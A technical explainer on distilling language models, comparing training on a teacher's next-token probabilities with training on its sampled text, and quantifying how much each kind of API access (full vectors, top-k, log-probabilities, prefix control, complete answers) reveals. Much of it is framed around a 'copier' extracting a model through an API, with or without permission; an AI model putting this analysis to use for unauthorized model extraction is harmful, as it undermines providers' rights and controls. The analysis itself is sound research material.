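# Distilling a language model from its next-token probabilities or from its sampled text

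## What the two methods train on and what access each needs

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to transfer the behaviour of a large model to a smaller one that costs less to run. There are two ways to distill a language model. The first trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The second has the teacher write a large body of text and trains the student on it as if people had written it.

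A company that owns both models can use either method, but an outsider is limited to what the provider returns. Providers sell the use of their models through an API, an interface that takes a prompt from a customer's program and returns the model's answer, with or without the probabilities behind it. A *copier* is anyone who trains a student, with or without permission, on a teacher they can reach only through an API. How much a copier loses without the probabilities depends on how the two methods are related, and they are more closely related than their descriptions suggest.

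### Probabilities and how to compare them

A language model reads and writes tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, often 100,000 or more in current models. For any prefix, meaning all the text before the token to be predicted, the model computes one raw score per vocabulary entry. This score is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

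$$q(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/\tau)}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The number $\tau$ is the temperature, normally 1. A lower temperature makes the most likely tokens more likely, and a higher one makes the probabilities more even. The result is the probability vector, which has one probability for every token in the vocabulary. To write text, the model draws a token at random according to the vector, adds it to the prefix, and starts again, until it draws a special token that ends the text.

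Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C. At some prefix the teacher's vector is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student's is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the student underrates A and overrates B. Cross-entropy puts a number on the mismatch. If the next token turns out to be A, the student pays a penalty of −log 0.6, which is 0.511 with natural logarithms. For B the penalty is 1.204 and for C it is 2.303. Cross-entropy is the average penalty, with the teacher's probabilities as weights:

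$$0.7 \times 0.511 + 0.2 \times 1.204 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.829$$

Even a perfect copy would pay something, because the teacher's own choices are partly random. A student with exactly the teacher's vector would pay 0.802, a quantity known as the teacher's entropy. The remaining 0.027 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is the only part that training can remove. In symbols, with $q$ for the teacher and $p$ for the student:

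$$-\sum_v q(v)\log p(v) \;=\; H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The student has no influence on $H(q)$, so minimising the cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the divergence, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The divergence is not symmetric. Weighting by the teacher's probabilities gives the *forward* KL, which is 0.027 here, and swapping the two models gives the *reverse* KL, which is 0.029. The difference is trivial in this example but can be large when one model gives almost no probability to something that is likely under the other.

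### The two objectives

In *KD4MT*, a survey of distillation in machine translation, De Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2026) credit Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil with introducing the method in 2006 as a way of compressing models, and Hinton, Vinyals and Dean with naming it in 2015. Hinton's version was for classifiers. An ordinary training label records only the right answer, whereas the teacher's output also includes a probability for each wrong one. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a photograph labelled "cat" to which a teacher assigns 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. In almost half of the 105 papers that de Gibert and colleagues reviewed, the student had as many parameters as the teacher, so distillation is no longer used only for compression.

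A classifier makes one prediction per input. A translation, or a chatbot's answer, is a long chain of predictions, each of which depends on the ones before. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wrote down two ways of carrying distillation over to chains. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ a text, and $y_{<t}$ the part of the text before position $t$. Word-level distillation takes some existing text and adds up the cross-entropy at every position:

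$$L_{\text{word}}(y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} q(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Despite the name, the units are tokens in any modern model. Sequence-level distillation treats each whole text as a single outcome and compares the two models' probabilities for complete texts:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{y} q(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

The second sum runs over every text the teacher could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and texts of 100 tokens, that is $10^{500}$ terms, too many to compute. Kim and Rush replaced the sum with one text per source sentence, found by beam search, which extends a handful of the most probable partial texts step by step and returns the best complete one. In a footnote, they mention the alternative most relevant here, which is to draw texts at random from the teacher and average −log $p(y \mid x)$ over them.

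Some authors call the two methods soft and hard distillation. Lambert notes that in everyday use "distillation" means almost any training on a stronger model's outputs, while in the technical sense it means matching that model's probabilities.

### Why the two losses agree on average

Kim and Rush used the word-level loss on prefixes from human translations, and they correctly described it as "inherently different" from their other objective, since that one sums over exponentially many texts. The two objectives no longer differ if the prefixes come from the teacher instead.

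The argument takes three steps. First, a model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm is a sum, and the sequence-level loss becomes

$$L_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[-\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}$ means the average over texts drawn from the teacher. Second, look at a single position $t$. Its term involves only the prefix and the token that comes next, so the average splits into two stages: the teacher writes the prefix, then draws one more token. For a fixed prefix, the second stage gives

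$$\sum_v q(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big(-\log p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

which is exactly the word-level term at that position. Third, adding the positions back up gives

$$L_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[L_{\text{word}}(y)\big]$$

The expected loss on texts sampled from the teacher equals the word-level loss averaged over prefixes that the teacher wrote. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) both prove the equivalent form for KL divergence. The target is therefore the teacher's full distribution, whether a student trains on sampled text or on the teacher's next-token probabilities.

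The two methods differ in how noisy their training signals are. The table illustrates this for the toy prefix, giving the loss for each kind of training signal and the push that one small training step exerts on the student's three logits. For cross-entropy, that push is the target minus the student's current probability vector, and a sampled token counts as a target with probability 1 on that token.

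| Training signal at the prefix | Loss | Push on A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.829 | +0.1, −0.1, 0 |
| Sampled token A (70% of draws) | 0.511 | +0.4, −0.3, −0.1 |
| Sampled token B (20%) | 1.204 | −0.6, +0.7, −0.1 |
| Sampled token C (10%) | 2.303 | −0.6, −0.3, +0.9 |
| Average over the draws | 0.829 | +0.1, −0.1, 0 |

The averages match the full vector in every column, but each individual draw differs substantially from it. When the teacher draws B, the step raises the student's probability for B, which is already too high. The standard deviation of the one-token loss is 0.56, about twenty times the 0.027 by which the student's loss can still fall.

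*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proves the general version for estimates of KL divergence. It compares an estimate from sampled tokens alone with one that computes the exact divergence between the two models' vectors at every position of the same texts. Both are right on average, and the second never has higher variance. Some noise remains because the prefixes are still sampled at random, and a copier with full vectors for a hundred texts has no direct information about prefixes that appear only in other texts.

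Because the two methods share a minimum, they also share its defects. If the student is too small to match the teacher, some divergence remains at the end of training, and Zucchet and Linderman show that the student's average entropy then exceeds the teacher's by exactly the remaining divergence. Their proof assumes only a softmax output layer and training that has converged. In expectation, such a student spreads its probability too widely whether it trained on vectors or on samples.

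However, the identity concerns expected losses, and a copier has only a finite file of texts. A long prefix almost never occurs twice in such a file, so the file gives only one next token for it. The loss on that token is lowest when the student gives it a probability of 1, and a student large enough to memorise the file could do that. With the full vector for the same prefix, the loss is lowest when the student predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), however short the file. Training on text still works because the student uses the same weights for every prefix, so draws at thousands of similar prefixes average out, roughly as repeated draws at one prefix would.

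### Where the identity fails

The derivation holds only if the teacher sampled each next token from the distribution the student is supposed to match and also generated the prefixes. In practice, one or the other of these conditions often fails.

Beam search looks for the most probable text instead of sampling from the teacher's distribution. At the toy prefix it would pick A nearly every time, so a student trained on its output would learn to give B and C almost no probability. Kim and Rush's students did become far more peaked. One put 16.9% of its probability on its own top translation, against 0.9% for the same model without distillation. A student trained on text sampled from the teacher's distribution has the opposite error, spreading its probability too widely.

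Sampling at a low temperature has a milder form of the same effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the teacher's (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.91, 0.07, 0.02), and a student trained on the resulting text converges on the sharpened vector. The two methods still match if the word-level loss also uses that vector, but both then train the student toward the teacher at 0.5 rather than at 1.0. Piskorz and colleagues set the teacher's temperature to 0.5 both for writing text and for computing the loss, because at 1.0 the teacher's longer texts sometimes degenerated near the end. A copier who buys text from an API with a fixed or unknown temperature also trains toward the teacher at that temperature, without having chosen it.

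The second requirement fails when word-level training uses text from elsewhere, such as human translations or web pages. Each probability vector still comes from the teacher, so a student able to match the teacher at every prefix would still learn to do so. Real students cannot match it everywhere, so what they learn depends on how heavily each prefix is weighted. Training on human text favors the prefixes that people write, while the sequence-level loss weights each prefix by how often the teacher would produce it. Many recipes also add the ordinary loss on human-written answers, and matching the teacher then no longer minimizes the total loss.

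A similar identity holds when the student writes the prefixes, as in on-policy distillation. Piskorz and colleagues show that the next-token reverse KL, summed over text the student wrote, equals the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over whole texts. Forward KL on the student's text and reverse KL on the teacher's text generally equal neither the forward nor the reverse KL over whole texts.

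The identity sums losses over positions, but much training code divides each text's total loss by its length. A token in a 10-token answer then gets a hundred times the weight of one in a 1,000-token answer, and the equality no longer holds exactly. Piskorz and colleagues note that this applies to their own experiments.

### A ladder of access

In learning theory, *evaluator access* means being able to ask the teacher how probable a given token or text is, and *generator access* means being able only to draw texts from it. Distilling from next-token probabilities uses evaluator access, while distilling from sampled text needs only generator access. For a language model, evaluator access to every next token includes generator access, since a copier who can look up the probabilities can use them to sample text one token at a time. Generator access does not include evaluator access, because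 token frequencies in the samples only approximate the teacher's probabilities.

Real interfaces fall between the extremes. Here is what five kinds of access would reveal at the toy prefix:

| Access | What the copier sees |
|---|---|
| Full vector at any prefix | A 0.7, B 0.2, C 0.1 |
| Top-k, here with k = 2 | A 0.7, B 0.2 |
| Probability of one named token | 0.2, on asking about B |
| Samples from a chosen prefix | A, A, B, A, C, A, … for as long as the copier keeps asking |
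| Complete answers only | one token, if an answer happens to pass through this prefix |

The full vector allows every form of training described so far, on text from any source and with either direction of KL. However, comparing vectors entry by entry requires the two models to share a vocabulary, so Piskorz and colleagues took teachers and students from the same model family. Training on sampled text doesn't require a shared vocabulary, because the student's tokenizer can split the teacher's answers into the student's own tokens.

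Top-k access returns only the k most probable tokens with their probabilities. Owners of both models often use only the top k as well, to save computation and bandwidth. One way to handle the missing probability is to rescale both models' top-k probabilities so that they add up to 1; *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (2024) gives the formula. Rescaling preserves the ratios among the top tokens and discards the rest. With k = 2 in the toy case, a student at (0.35, 0.10, 0.55) would have a loss no higher than a perfect copy's, because its probabilities for A and B are in the right ratio of 7 to 2, even though it gives the third token 0.55 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The other way is to combine all tokens outside the top k into one extra category. This would detect the student's error, because its extra category has a probability of 0.55 and the teacher's has 0.1. But in a vocabulary of 100,000,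 the extra category does not show how the teacher divides the remaining probability among the thousands of tokens in it.

Knowing the teacher's probability for a named token doesn't help a copier minimize the basic loss on the teacher's own text, because the teacher's log-probability is a constant in that loss and doesn't affect the student's updates. It does let the copier measure how far the student is from the teacher. It also makes on-policy distillation possible, in which the student writes a text and the teacher scores it. In the version Lambert describes, the training signal for each token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so one number per position is enough. This access is not strictly weaker than top-k access, because a copier can name a rare token that a top-k list would leave out. A copier could in principle assemble the full probability vector by naming every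 token in turn, using one query per vocabulary entry.

Below this level of access, the copier has only generator access, so it can sample the teacher's text but not see its probabilities. Zucchet and Linderman observe that a copier with only samples can't use the reverse KL or any other divergence that requires the teacher's probabilities. That leaves the forward KL, which it can minimize by ordinary next-token training on the samples. They describe pretraining the same way, with the unknown process that produces human text as the teacher.

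A copier that sees only sampled text still benefits from prefix control, the ability to set the exact text that the teacher continues, including a partly written answer. It can sample repeatedly from one prefix and count the next tokens to estimate their probabilities, or request continuations of text that the teacher would rarely write unprompted.

When the copier receives only complete answers, it chooses the prompt and the teacher generates everything after it. Apart from the first few tokens of an answer, almost every prefix appears only once. Sequence-level distillation needs only these answers, and if the provider samples at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens, the identity holds in full. Many current models first write reasoning that the provider hides, so the answer's tokens depend on a prefix that the copier sees only in part. Training on such answers still has a well-defined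 target, which is the teacher's distribution over answers averaged across all the reasoning it might have done. The student has to learn that distribution without seeing any of the reasoning.

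## How many samples a probability vector is worth

Each token the teacher samples can be written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 at that token and a 0 everywhere else. This vector is a rough estimate of the teacher's whole probability vector. It is right on average, and averaging over more samples reduces the noise.

The number of samples one probability vector can replace depends on what the copier wants to know and how precisely, and it can be a couple of dozen or many thousands. But when a recent model writes out its reasoning, it gives nearly all its probability to a single token at about half of the positions. At those positions, a vector adds little to what one sample shows about the text the teacher will write.

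### The noise in one training step

The pushes in the earlier table are gradients with their signs reversed. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises with each of the student's logits. For a sampled token $y$, the loss is $-\log p(y) = -z_y + \log\sum_u \exp(z_u)$, and its slope with respect to the logit of token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\big(-\log p(y)\big) = p(v) - \mathbf{1}[v=y]$$

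The last term is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the full derivation.

At the toy prefix, the teacher's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student's are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The full vector gives the true gradient, (−0.1, 0.1, 0). The squared distance between a one-sample gradient and the true one averages 1 − (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.46, which is 23 times the true gradient's squared length of 0.02. Averaging $m$ draws divides this mean squared error by $m$. The copier therefore needs 23 draws to bring the typical error down to the gradient's length, and 2,300 to bring it down to a tenth of that length.

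The number of draws needed grows as training succeeds, because the signal shrinks as the student approaches the teacher's vector, while the noise depends only on that vector. Once the student has reached (0.69, 0.21, 0.1), the squared signal is 0.0002, and estimating the gradient to within a tenth of its length, as before, takes 230,000 draws. The full vector gives the exact gradient at this prefix however close the student gets. Sampling can still be sensible for someone who owns both models and wants to save storage by keeping only a few sampled tokens per position.

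### What a rare token costs

Suppose the copier wants one particular probability $p$ and can sample repeatedly from the same prefix. After $m$ draws, the token's observed frequency has a variance of $p(1-p)/m$. Dividing the standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error $d$, and solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{1-p}{p\,d^2}$$

Estimating a probability with a relative error $d$ of 10% takes 43 draws for token A, at 0.7, and 900 for token C, at 0.1. It takes 9,900 draws for a token with a probability of 0.01 and 99,900 for one at 0.001. Since $d$ is one standard deviation, about a third of these estimates will still be off by more than 10%.

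That precision may not be necessary. A 10% error on a token with a probability of 0.01 is an absolute error of 0.001, and it adds only about 0.00005 to the KL divergence. But this also means a student can have a low average loss and still be badly wrong about how the teacher ranks its unlikely tokens. Learning what the teacher almost never does takes far more samples than learning what it usually does.

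### Soft labels as variance reduction

The same reasoning explains why distillation helps ordinary classifiers. *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) treats each training label as a random draw from the labels its input could have had. If a "Bayes teacher" supplied the true probabilities of those labels, the loss computed from them would have the same expected value as the loss computed from the recorded labels, and its variance would be no higher.

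*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows from the law of total variance. The variance of the loss has one part that comes from which inputs are in the dataset and another that comes from which label each input got. Using the true probabilities removes only the label part. At the toy prefix, that part is 0.32, the square of the 0.56 standard deviation computed earlier. The probabilities don't reduce the variance when only one label is possible or when the student's loss is the same for every possible label, because the label part is already zero.

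Menon and colleagues checked this on artificial data whose true probabilities they could compute. They trained a linear classifier to separate two overlapping clouds of points in ten dimensions, using training sets of various sizes and repeating the experiment 100 times at each size. Training on the true probabilities gave noticeably higher accuracy when there were few examples. With more examples, ordinary labels did about as well, as one would expect if the advantage came mainly from reducing noise.

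Real teachers only approximate the truth. If $R$ is the student's true expected loss and $\tilde R$ is its loss on $N$ examples labelled by the teacher, then Menon and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{V}{N} + c\,\big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p^{t}-p^{*}\rVert\big)^2$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the loss under the teacher's soft labels, $c$ is a constant, and the last term measures how far the teacher's probabilities $p^t$ are from the true ones $p^*$. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. With few examples, even a mediocre teacher can help because it removes so much noise. With enough examples, the teacher's errors dominate, and the student would learn better from real labels. The inequality gives only an upper bound, which Menon and colleagues warn may be loose.

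Their experiments do follow the pattern, however. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 categories, they trained teachers of increasing depth and distilled each into the same 8-layer student. The deeper teachers classified more accurately, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. In a second test, they distorted a teacher's probabilities without changing which answer it ranked first, and the students' accuracy fell. Fang and colleagues conclude that the teacher's signal should get less weight on inputs where the teacher is unreliable.

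If the goal is to copy the teacher faithfully, the teacher's own vector is $p^*$ by definition, so the second term vanishes and only the noise remains. A badly calibrated teacher is then no reason to prefer samples, because its samples have the same miscalibration on average, plus noise. The second term returns if the API reports probabilities that differ from the ones it samples with, or if the copier cares more about right answers than about resembling the teacher. In the latter case, the remedy is data from another source.

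### Measuring the distance between two models

Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, quantify the gap between the two kinds of access for whole texts. They estimate how far apart two language models are, for example two providers' versions of the same open model. They use total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event. Someone who sees one text and guesses which of the two models wrote it can be right at most 50% of the time if the distance is 0, and at most 55% if it is 0.1.

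With probabilities, the method is simple. Draw a text $y$ from the teacher and work out how probable each model finds it, position by position. Then average the shortfall of the student's probability over many such texts:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)\right]$$

At the toy prefix, only A has a shortfall, of 1 − 0.6/0.7 = 0.143. A comes up 70% of the time, so the distance is 0.1. Every term in the average lies between 0 and 1, so roughly $1/e^2$ texts are enough for an error of $e$, or about $n/e^2$ queries for texts of $n$ tokens. Price and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

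A copier who can only sample has to estimate $q(y)$ by repeatedly drawing the next token after each prefix in the text. The estimate of $q(y)$ is the product of the next-token estimates, so their relative errors accumulate. To keep the total error steady, the number of draws per position has to grow with $n$, and there are $n$ positions. The best method that Price and colleagues found needs about $n^2K/e^2$ queries, where $K$ is the largest number of tokens that can follow any prefix. $K$ is often much smaller than the vocabulary, because many deployments sample only from the top few tokens. The developers of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, recommend sampling from the top 20 of 151,643 tokens.

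They also prove a minimum of about $nK/e^2$. The proof uses a pair of models that nearly always write the same filler token and produce an informative one only about once per text, so most queries reveal nothing. For texts of 100 tokens, with 20 possible tokens per position and an error of 0.1, the formulas give:

| Access | Queries, up to constants and logarithms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full vectors | $n/e^2$ | 10,000 |
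| Samples from chosen prefixes, proved minimum | $nK/e^2$ | 200,000 |
| Samples from chosen prefixes, best known method | $n^2K/e^2$ | 20,000,000 |

The formulas drop constants and logarithms, so the example column can be used to compare methods but not to estimate how many queries each one needs. With the constants included, the full-vector method needs about 45,000 queries to succeed 90% of the time. In this example, learning from samples takes between 20 and 2,000 times as many queries as learning from vectors. The ends of that range differ by a factor of $n$, and nobody has yet shown which is closer to the true ratio.

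In a third kind of access, each query returns a noisy vector that is correct on average and has relative variance $\sigma^2$. The number of queries needed is then about $(n + n^2\sigma^2)/e^2$. Exact vectors have $\sigma^2 = 0$, which gives the top row of the table. A sampled token, read as a one-hot vector, has a $\sigma^2$ equal to the number of possible tokens minus one, which is 2 at the toy prefix and at most $K-1$ in general. Substituting this into the formula gives the bottom row.

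This version exists because real servers return slightly different probabilities for the same prefix, depending on which other requests they process at the same time. In one of the noisier configurations that Price and colleagues measured, $\sigma$ was 0.019. With $n = 100$, the noise term is 3.6 and the exact term is 100, so noisy log-probabilities are nearly as good as exact ones. A sampled token has the same kind of noise, with tens of thousands of times the variance.

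Experiments suggest that the gap also appears outside the theoretical worst case. On an artificial pair of models with two possible tokens per position and texts of 128 tokens, sampling took about 600 times as many queries as full vectors to reach an error of 0.05, and the ratio grew for smaller errors. On text from a real model, the least likely token in a typical 500-token sequence had a probability of about 0.0008. A simple sampling estimate recovered only 16% of the true distance, even after 250,000 extra draws per text.

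### From measuring a distance to training a student

These ratios don't carry over directly to distillation. Price and colleagues cite an older result that, without prefix control, even checking whether two arbitrary distributions over texts of $n$ binary tokens are identical takes at least on the order of $2^{n/2}$ complete texts. For 100 tokens, that is about $10^{15}$. Yet developers routinely train good students on far fewer complete answers.

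One reason is that the training loss is less sensitive to noise. One-hot samples leave its average gradient unchanged, and errors at different positions partly cancel. The distance formula multiplies estimates together and then takes a maximum, so noise in the estimates shifts the result, and only drawing many samples at each prefix removes the shift. The extra factor of $n$ in the best known sampling method comes from this resampling, which training a student doesn't require.

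Total variation over whole texts is also a stricter standard than most copiers need. Price and colleagues compared vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, on identical weights of a small Qwen model. Over 500-token texts, the total variation distance between the two was 0.586, about half of it from texts containing a token that one program's top-20 list had left out. A student at that distance from its teacher would match it as closely as the teacher matches itself on other software, which should be close enough for any copier.

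On the other hand, a student has to learn a vector for every prefix, whereas a distance is a single number. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) analyzes this problem for the simplest possible student, a lookup table with a separate entry for each input. The table below gives the paper's worst-case rates, where $S$ is the number of prefixes and $A$ is the number of possible tokens. The error is the total variation distance at a single prediction, averaged over prefixes. The last column assumes 1,000 prefixes and 20 tokens, and again omits constants and logarithms.

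| What comes with each of $N$ examples | Error | Examples for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled token | $\sqrt{SA/N}$ | 2,000,000 |
| The sampled token and its probability | $SA/N$ | 200,000 |
| The full vector | $S/N$ | 10,000 |

Here a vector is worth $A/e$ samples, or 200, and this number rises as the copier requires more accuracy. With full vectors, the student is exactly right at every prefix in its data, so all of its error comes from prefixes outside that data.

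The middle row matters for APIs that return the log-probability of each token they generate. That number doesn't help with the basic loss, but Zhao and Zhu show that it can be used in another loss, the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the sampled token. They also found that weighting each token's ordinary loss by its returned probability makes the student converge on the teacher's probabilities squared and rescaled, rather than on the probabilities themselves. At the toy prefix, the result is (0.91, 0.07, 0.02), which is exactly the teacher at a temperature of 0.5.

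For real text, $S$ exceeds any possible $N$, so the rates in the table guarantee nothing. The student has to pool draws from similar prefixes, which a language model, unlike a lookup table, can do. If 10,000 different prefixes in a file have nearly the same probability vector, the file in effect holds 10,000 draws from that vector, enough to estimate a probability of 0.01 to within about 10%. Zhao and Zhu list both this kind of generalisation and the student's earlier training among the things their analysis leaves out.

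Pooling works only as far as the student can identify which prefixes belong together. Where two similar prefixes have different vectors, averaging blurs a difference that the full vectors would show immediately. All of these counts also measure only how much information the data provide, and finding a good student can take an impractical amount of computation even when the data are sufficient.

### How much uncertainty there is to copy

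The noise in a sampled token depends on how spread out the teacher's vector is. When the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.998, the average squared error of a one-hot sample is below 0.004, compared with 0.46 at the toy prefix. Zhao and Zhu's analysis also shows this dependence. If the teacher is nearly deterministic at every input, the error from samples alone can fall in proportion to $1/N$, as it does with full vectors, instead of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

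Recent measurements show that much of the text from current models is like this. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen3-8B solve competition mathematics problems at a temperature of 1 and recorded the entropy at more than a million positions. At 50.64% of them the entropy was below 0.01, so the top token had a probability above 0.998. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The toy prefix has an entropy of 0.802, which would put it among the most uncertain fifth.

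Other measurements of reasoning text give similar results. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) covers 45.9 million tokens from three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the least uncertain 60% of those tokens contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) reports that the distribution of token entropy peaks near zero across seven models.

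Part of this comes from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compared Llama models before and after this stage, converting average entropy into an effective number of choices for the next token. Post-training cut that number by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer, which makes the model easier to copy from samples. The true numbers of choices are somewhat higher, because they removed the least likely tokens before measuring.

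How much a probability vector is worth also depends on the kind of text. In the experiments by Price and colleagues, the average probability of a sampled token was 0.70 when a small Qwen model wrote code and 0.54 when it wrote a story. Results on mathematics and code probably understate how much probabilities would help someone distilling a model's fiction or conversation.

The uncertain positions may also matter most. In the mathematics data of Wang and colleagues, the highest-entropy tokens were words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which set the direction of the next step, while the lowest-entropy tokens mostly finished a word or an expression. Reinforcement learning on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens worked about as well as training on all of them for the 8-billion-parameter model, and better for larger models. That was not distillation, but *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*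 (2026) found a similar pattern when distilling during pretraining, where the teacher's probabilities helped most on the hardest tokens. It compared distillation with training on ordinary text, not on samples from the teacher, so it doesn't show how many samples the probabilities replace.

Even where the next token is nearly certain, samples can fail to reveal which token is second most likely. If the top token has a probability of 0.998, a hundred draws from that prefix will all be that token about 82% of the time. An API that returned just the top two log-probabilities would identify the second token in one query.

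## What can be learned efficiently from samples, chosen prefixes and probabilities

For some teachers, collecting enough samples is far easier than computing a student from them. Learning theory therefore measures sample complexity, the number of queries a learner makes, separately from time complexity, how long it has to run. In *On the Quantum versus Classical Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Sweke, Seifert and colleagues (2020) call a learner efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial as the problem gets larger and the allowed error and chance of failure get smaller. Doubling the problem size multiplies a cubic running time by 8, whereas an exponential running time can double each time the size grows by one.

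Their main result concerns a family of distributions that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no ordinary computer can efficiently learn to generate from samples. They also gave a quantum algorithm that learns these distributions efficiently from the same kind of samples, which shows that the samples contain enough information and that the obstacle for an ordinary computer is the amount of computation.

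### What the learner produces

In 1994, Kearns and colleagues distinguished two things that a program that learns a distribution could produce. An evaluator takes an outcome and returns its probability, while a generator turns random bits into outcomes with the right frequencies. Tewari (2025) explains in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* that the choice hardly matters with unlimited computing time. Running a generator on every possible string of random bits and counting the outcomes gives their probabilities, but a generator that uses 100 random bits would have to be run $2^{100}$ times.

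With limited computing time, generating outcomes from a distribution can be easy while computing their probabilities is hard, or the reverse. Kearns and colleagues studied circuits of OR gates, in which each gate reads a few random bits and outputs 1 if any of them is 1. Suppose one gate reads bits 1 and 2 and another reads bits 2 and 3. Both output 1 for five of the eight possible inputs, so the outcome (1, 1) has probability 5/8. Generating an outcome takes one pass through the circuit, and a learner can efficiently find a generator as long as the number of bits per gate stays fixed. Computing an outcome's probability means counting the inputs that produce it, and for large circuits no efficient evaluator exists under a standard assumption about counting problems. Naor later constructed the opposite case, where anyone can compute an outcome's probability from public information, but producing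 new valid outcomes appears to require a secret key.

This distinction is about what the learner produces, whereas generator access and evaluator access describe what it can get from the teacher. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) formalises these kinds of access for language models. A learner with only samples could still aim for either kind of output.

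An ordinary student language model can both generate text and compute that text's probability, because it samples each token from a probability vector it has computed. When a model reasons before it answers, however, generating an answer is again easier than computing its probability. One run produces an answer, but the answer's exact probability is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, so even someone with the model's weights can only estimate it.

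### A hidden parity

In the noisy parity problem, the kind of access decides whether learning is feasible. The teacher's vocabulary has two tokens, 0 and 1. It writes 100 random bits, then a final bit that depends on the parity of the bits at a secret set of positions. The parity is 1 if those bits include an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The teacher writes the parity with probability 0.6 and the opposite bit with probability 0.4. A copier who finds the secret set can reproduce the teacher exactly.

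Suppose the copier sees only complete texts. The parity of the secret set matches the last bit 60% of the time, and the parity of any other set matches it 50% of the time. To tell them apart, the copier can check which set matches in more than 55% of the texts. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that an observed frequency strays this far from the true one. With $m$ texts, the chance is at most $e^{-2m(0.05)^2}$ for each set, so the copier needs

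$$2^{100}\, e^{-2m(0.05)^2} \le 0.01$$

to keep the total chance of failure below 1%. That takes about 14,800 texts, which is not many. But testing all $2^{100}$ sets would take about 40,000 years at a billion billion sets per second.

The copier also can't approach the answer gradually. If the secret set has 50 positions, a guess containing 49 of them and no others predicts the last bit no better than a coin flip. Some methods are faster than exhaustive search, but the running time of every known method still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of bits. Researchers widely believe that no efficient method exists, according to *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023).

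Prefix control makes the problem easy. The copier writes a prefix of 100 bits with a single 1, say at position 7, and samples the last bit repeatedly. If position 7 is in the secret set, the last bit is 1 with probability 0.6, and if not, with probability 0.4. A majority vote over $m$ samples gives the wrong answer with probability at most $e^{-2m(0.1)^2}$. There are 100 positions to test, so a total failure chance of 1% allows 0.0001 for each:

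$$e^{-2m(0.1)^2} \le 0.0001 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge 461$$

That makes 46,100 samples in all, about three times as many as the copier of complete texts needs in principle, but the only remaining computation is counting.

If the copier also gets the teacher's probabilities, one query per position is enough, because the probability of a final 1 is either 0.6 or 0.4. The copier needs 100 queries and makes no errors.

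Probabilities also help a copier who can't choose prefixes. If each complete text comes with the probability of its last bit, the copier knows whether that bit is the parity or its opposite, so the noise disappears. Each text then gives one linear equation about which positions are in the set, and 107 random texts determine all 100 unknowns with a failure chance below 1%. Here is what each combination requires:

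| | Sampled bits only | Probabilities as well |
|---|---|---|
| Copier chooses the prefix | 46,100 samples, then counting | 100 queries |
| Teacher writes the whole text | 14,800 texts, but no known efficient method | 107 texts, then linear equations |

For noisy parity, then, the copier can afford to lose either prefix control or probabilities, but not both.

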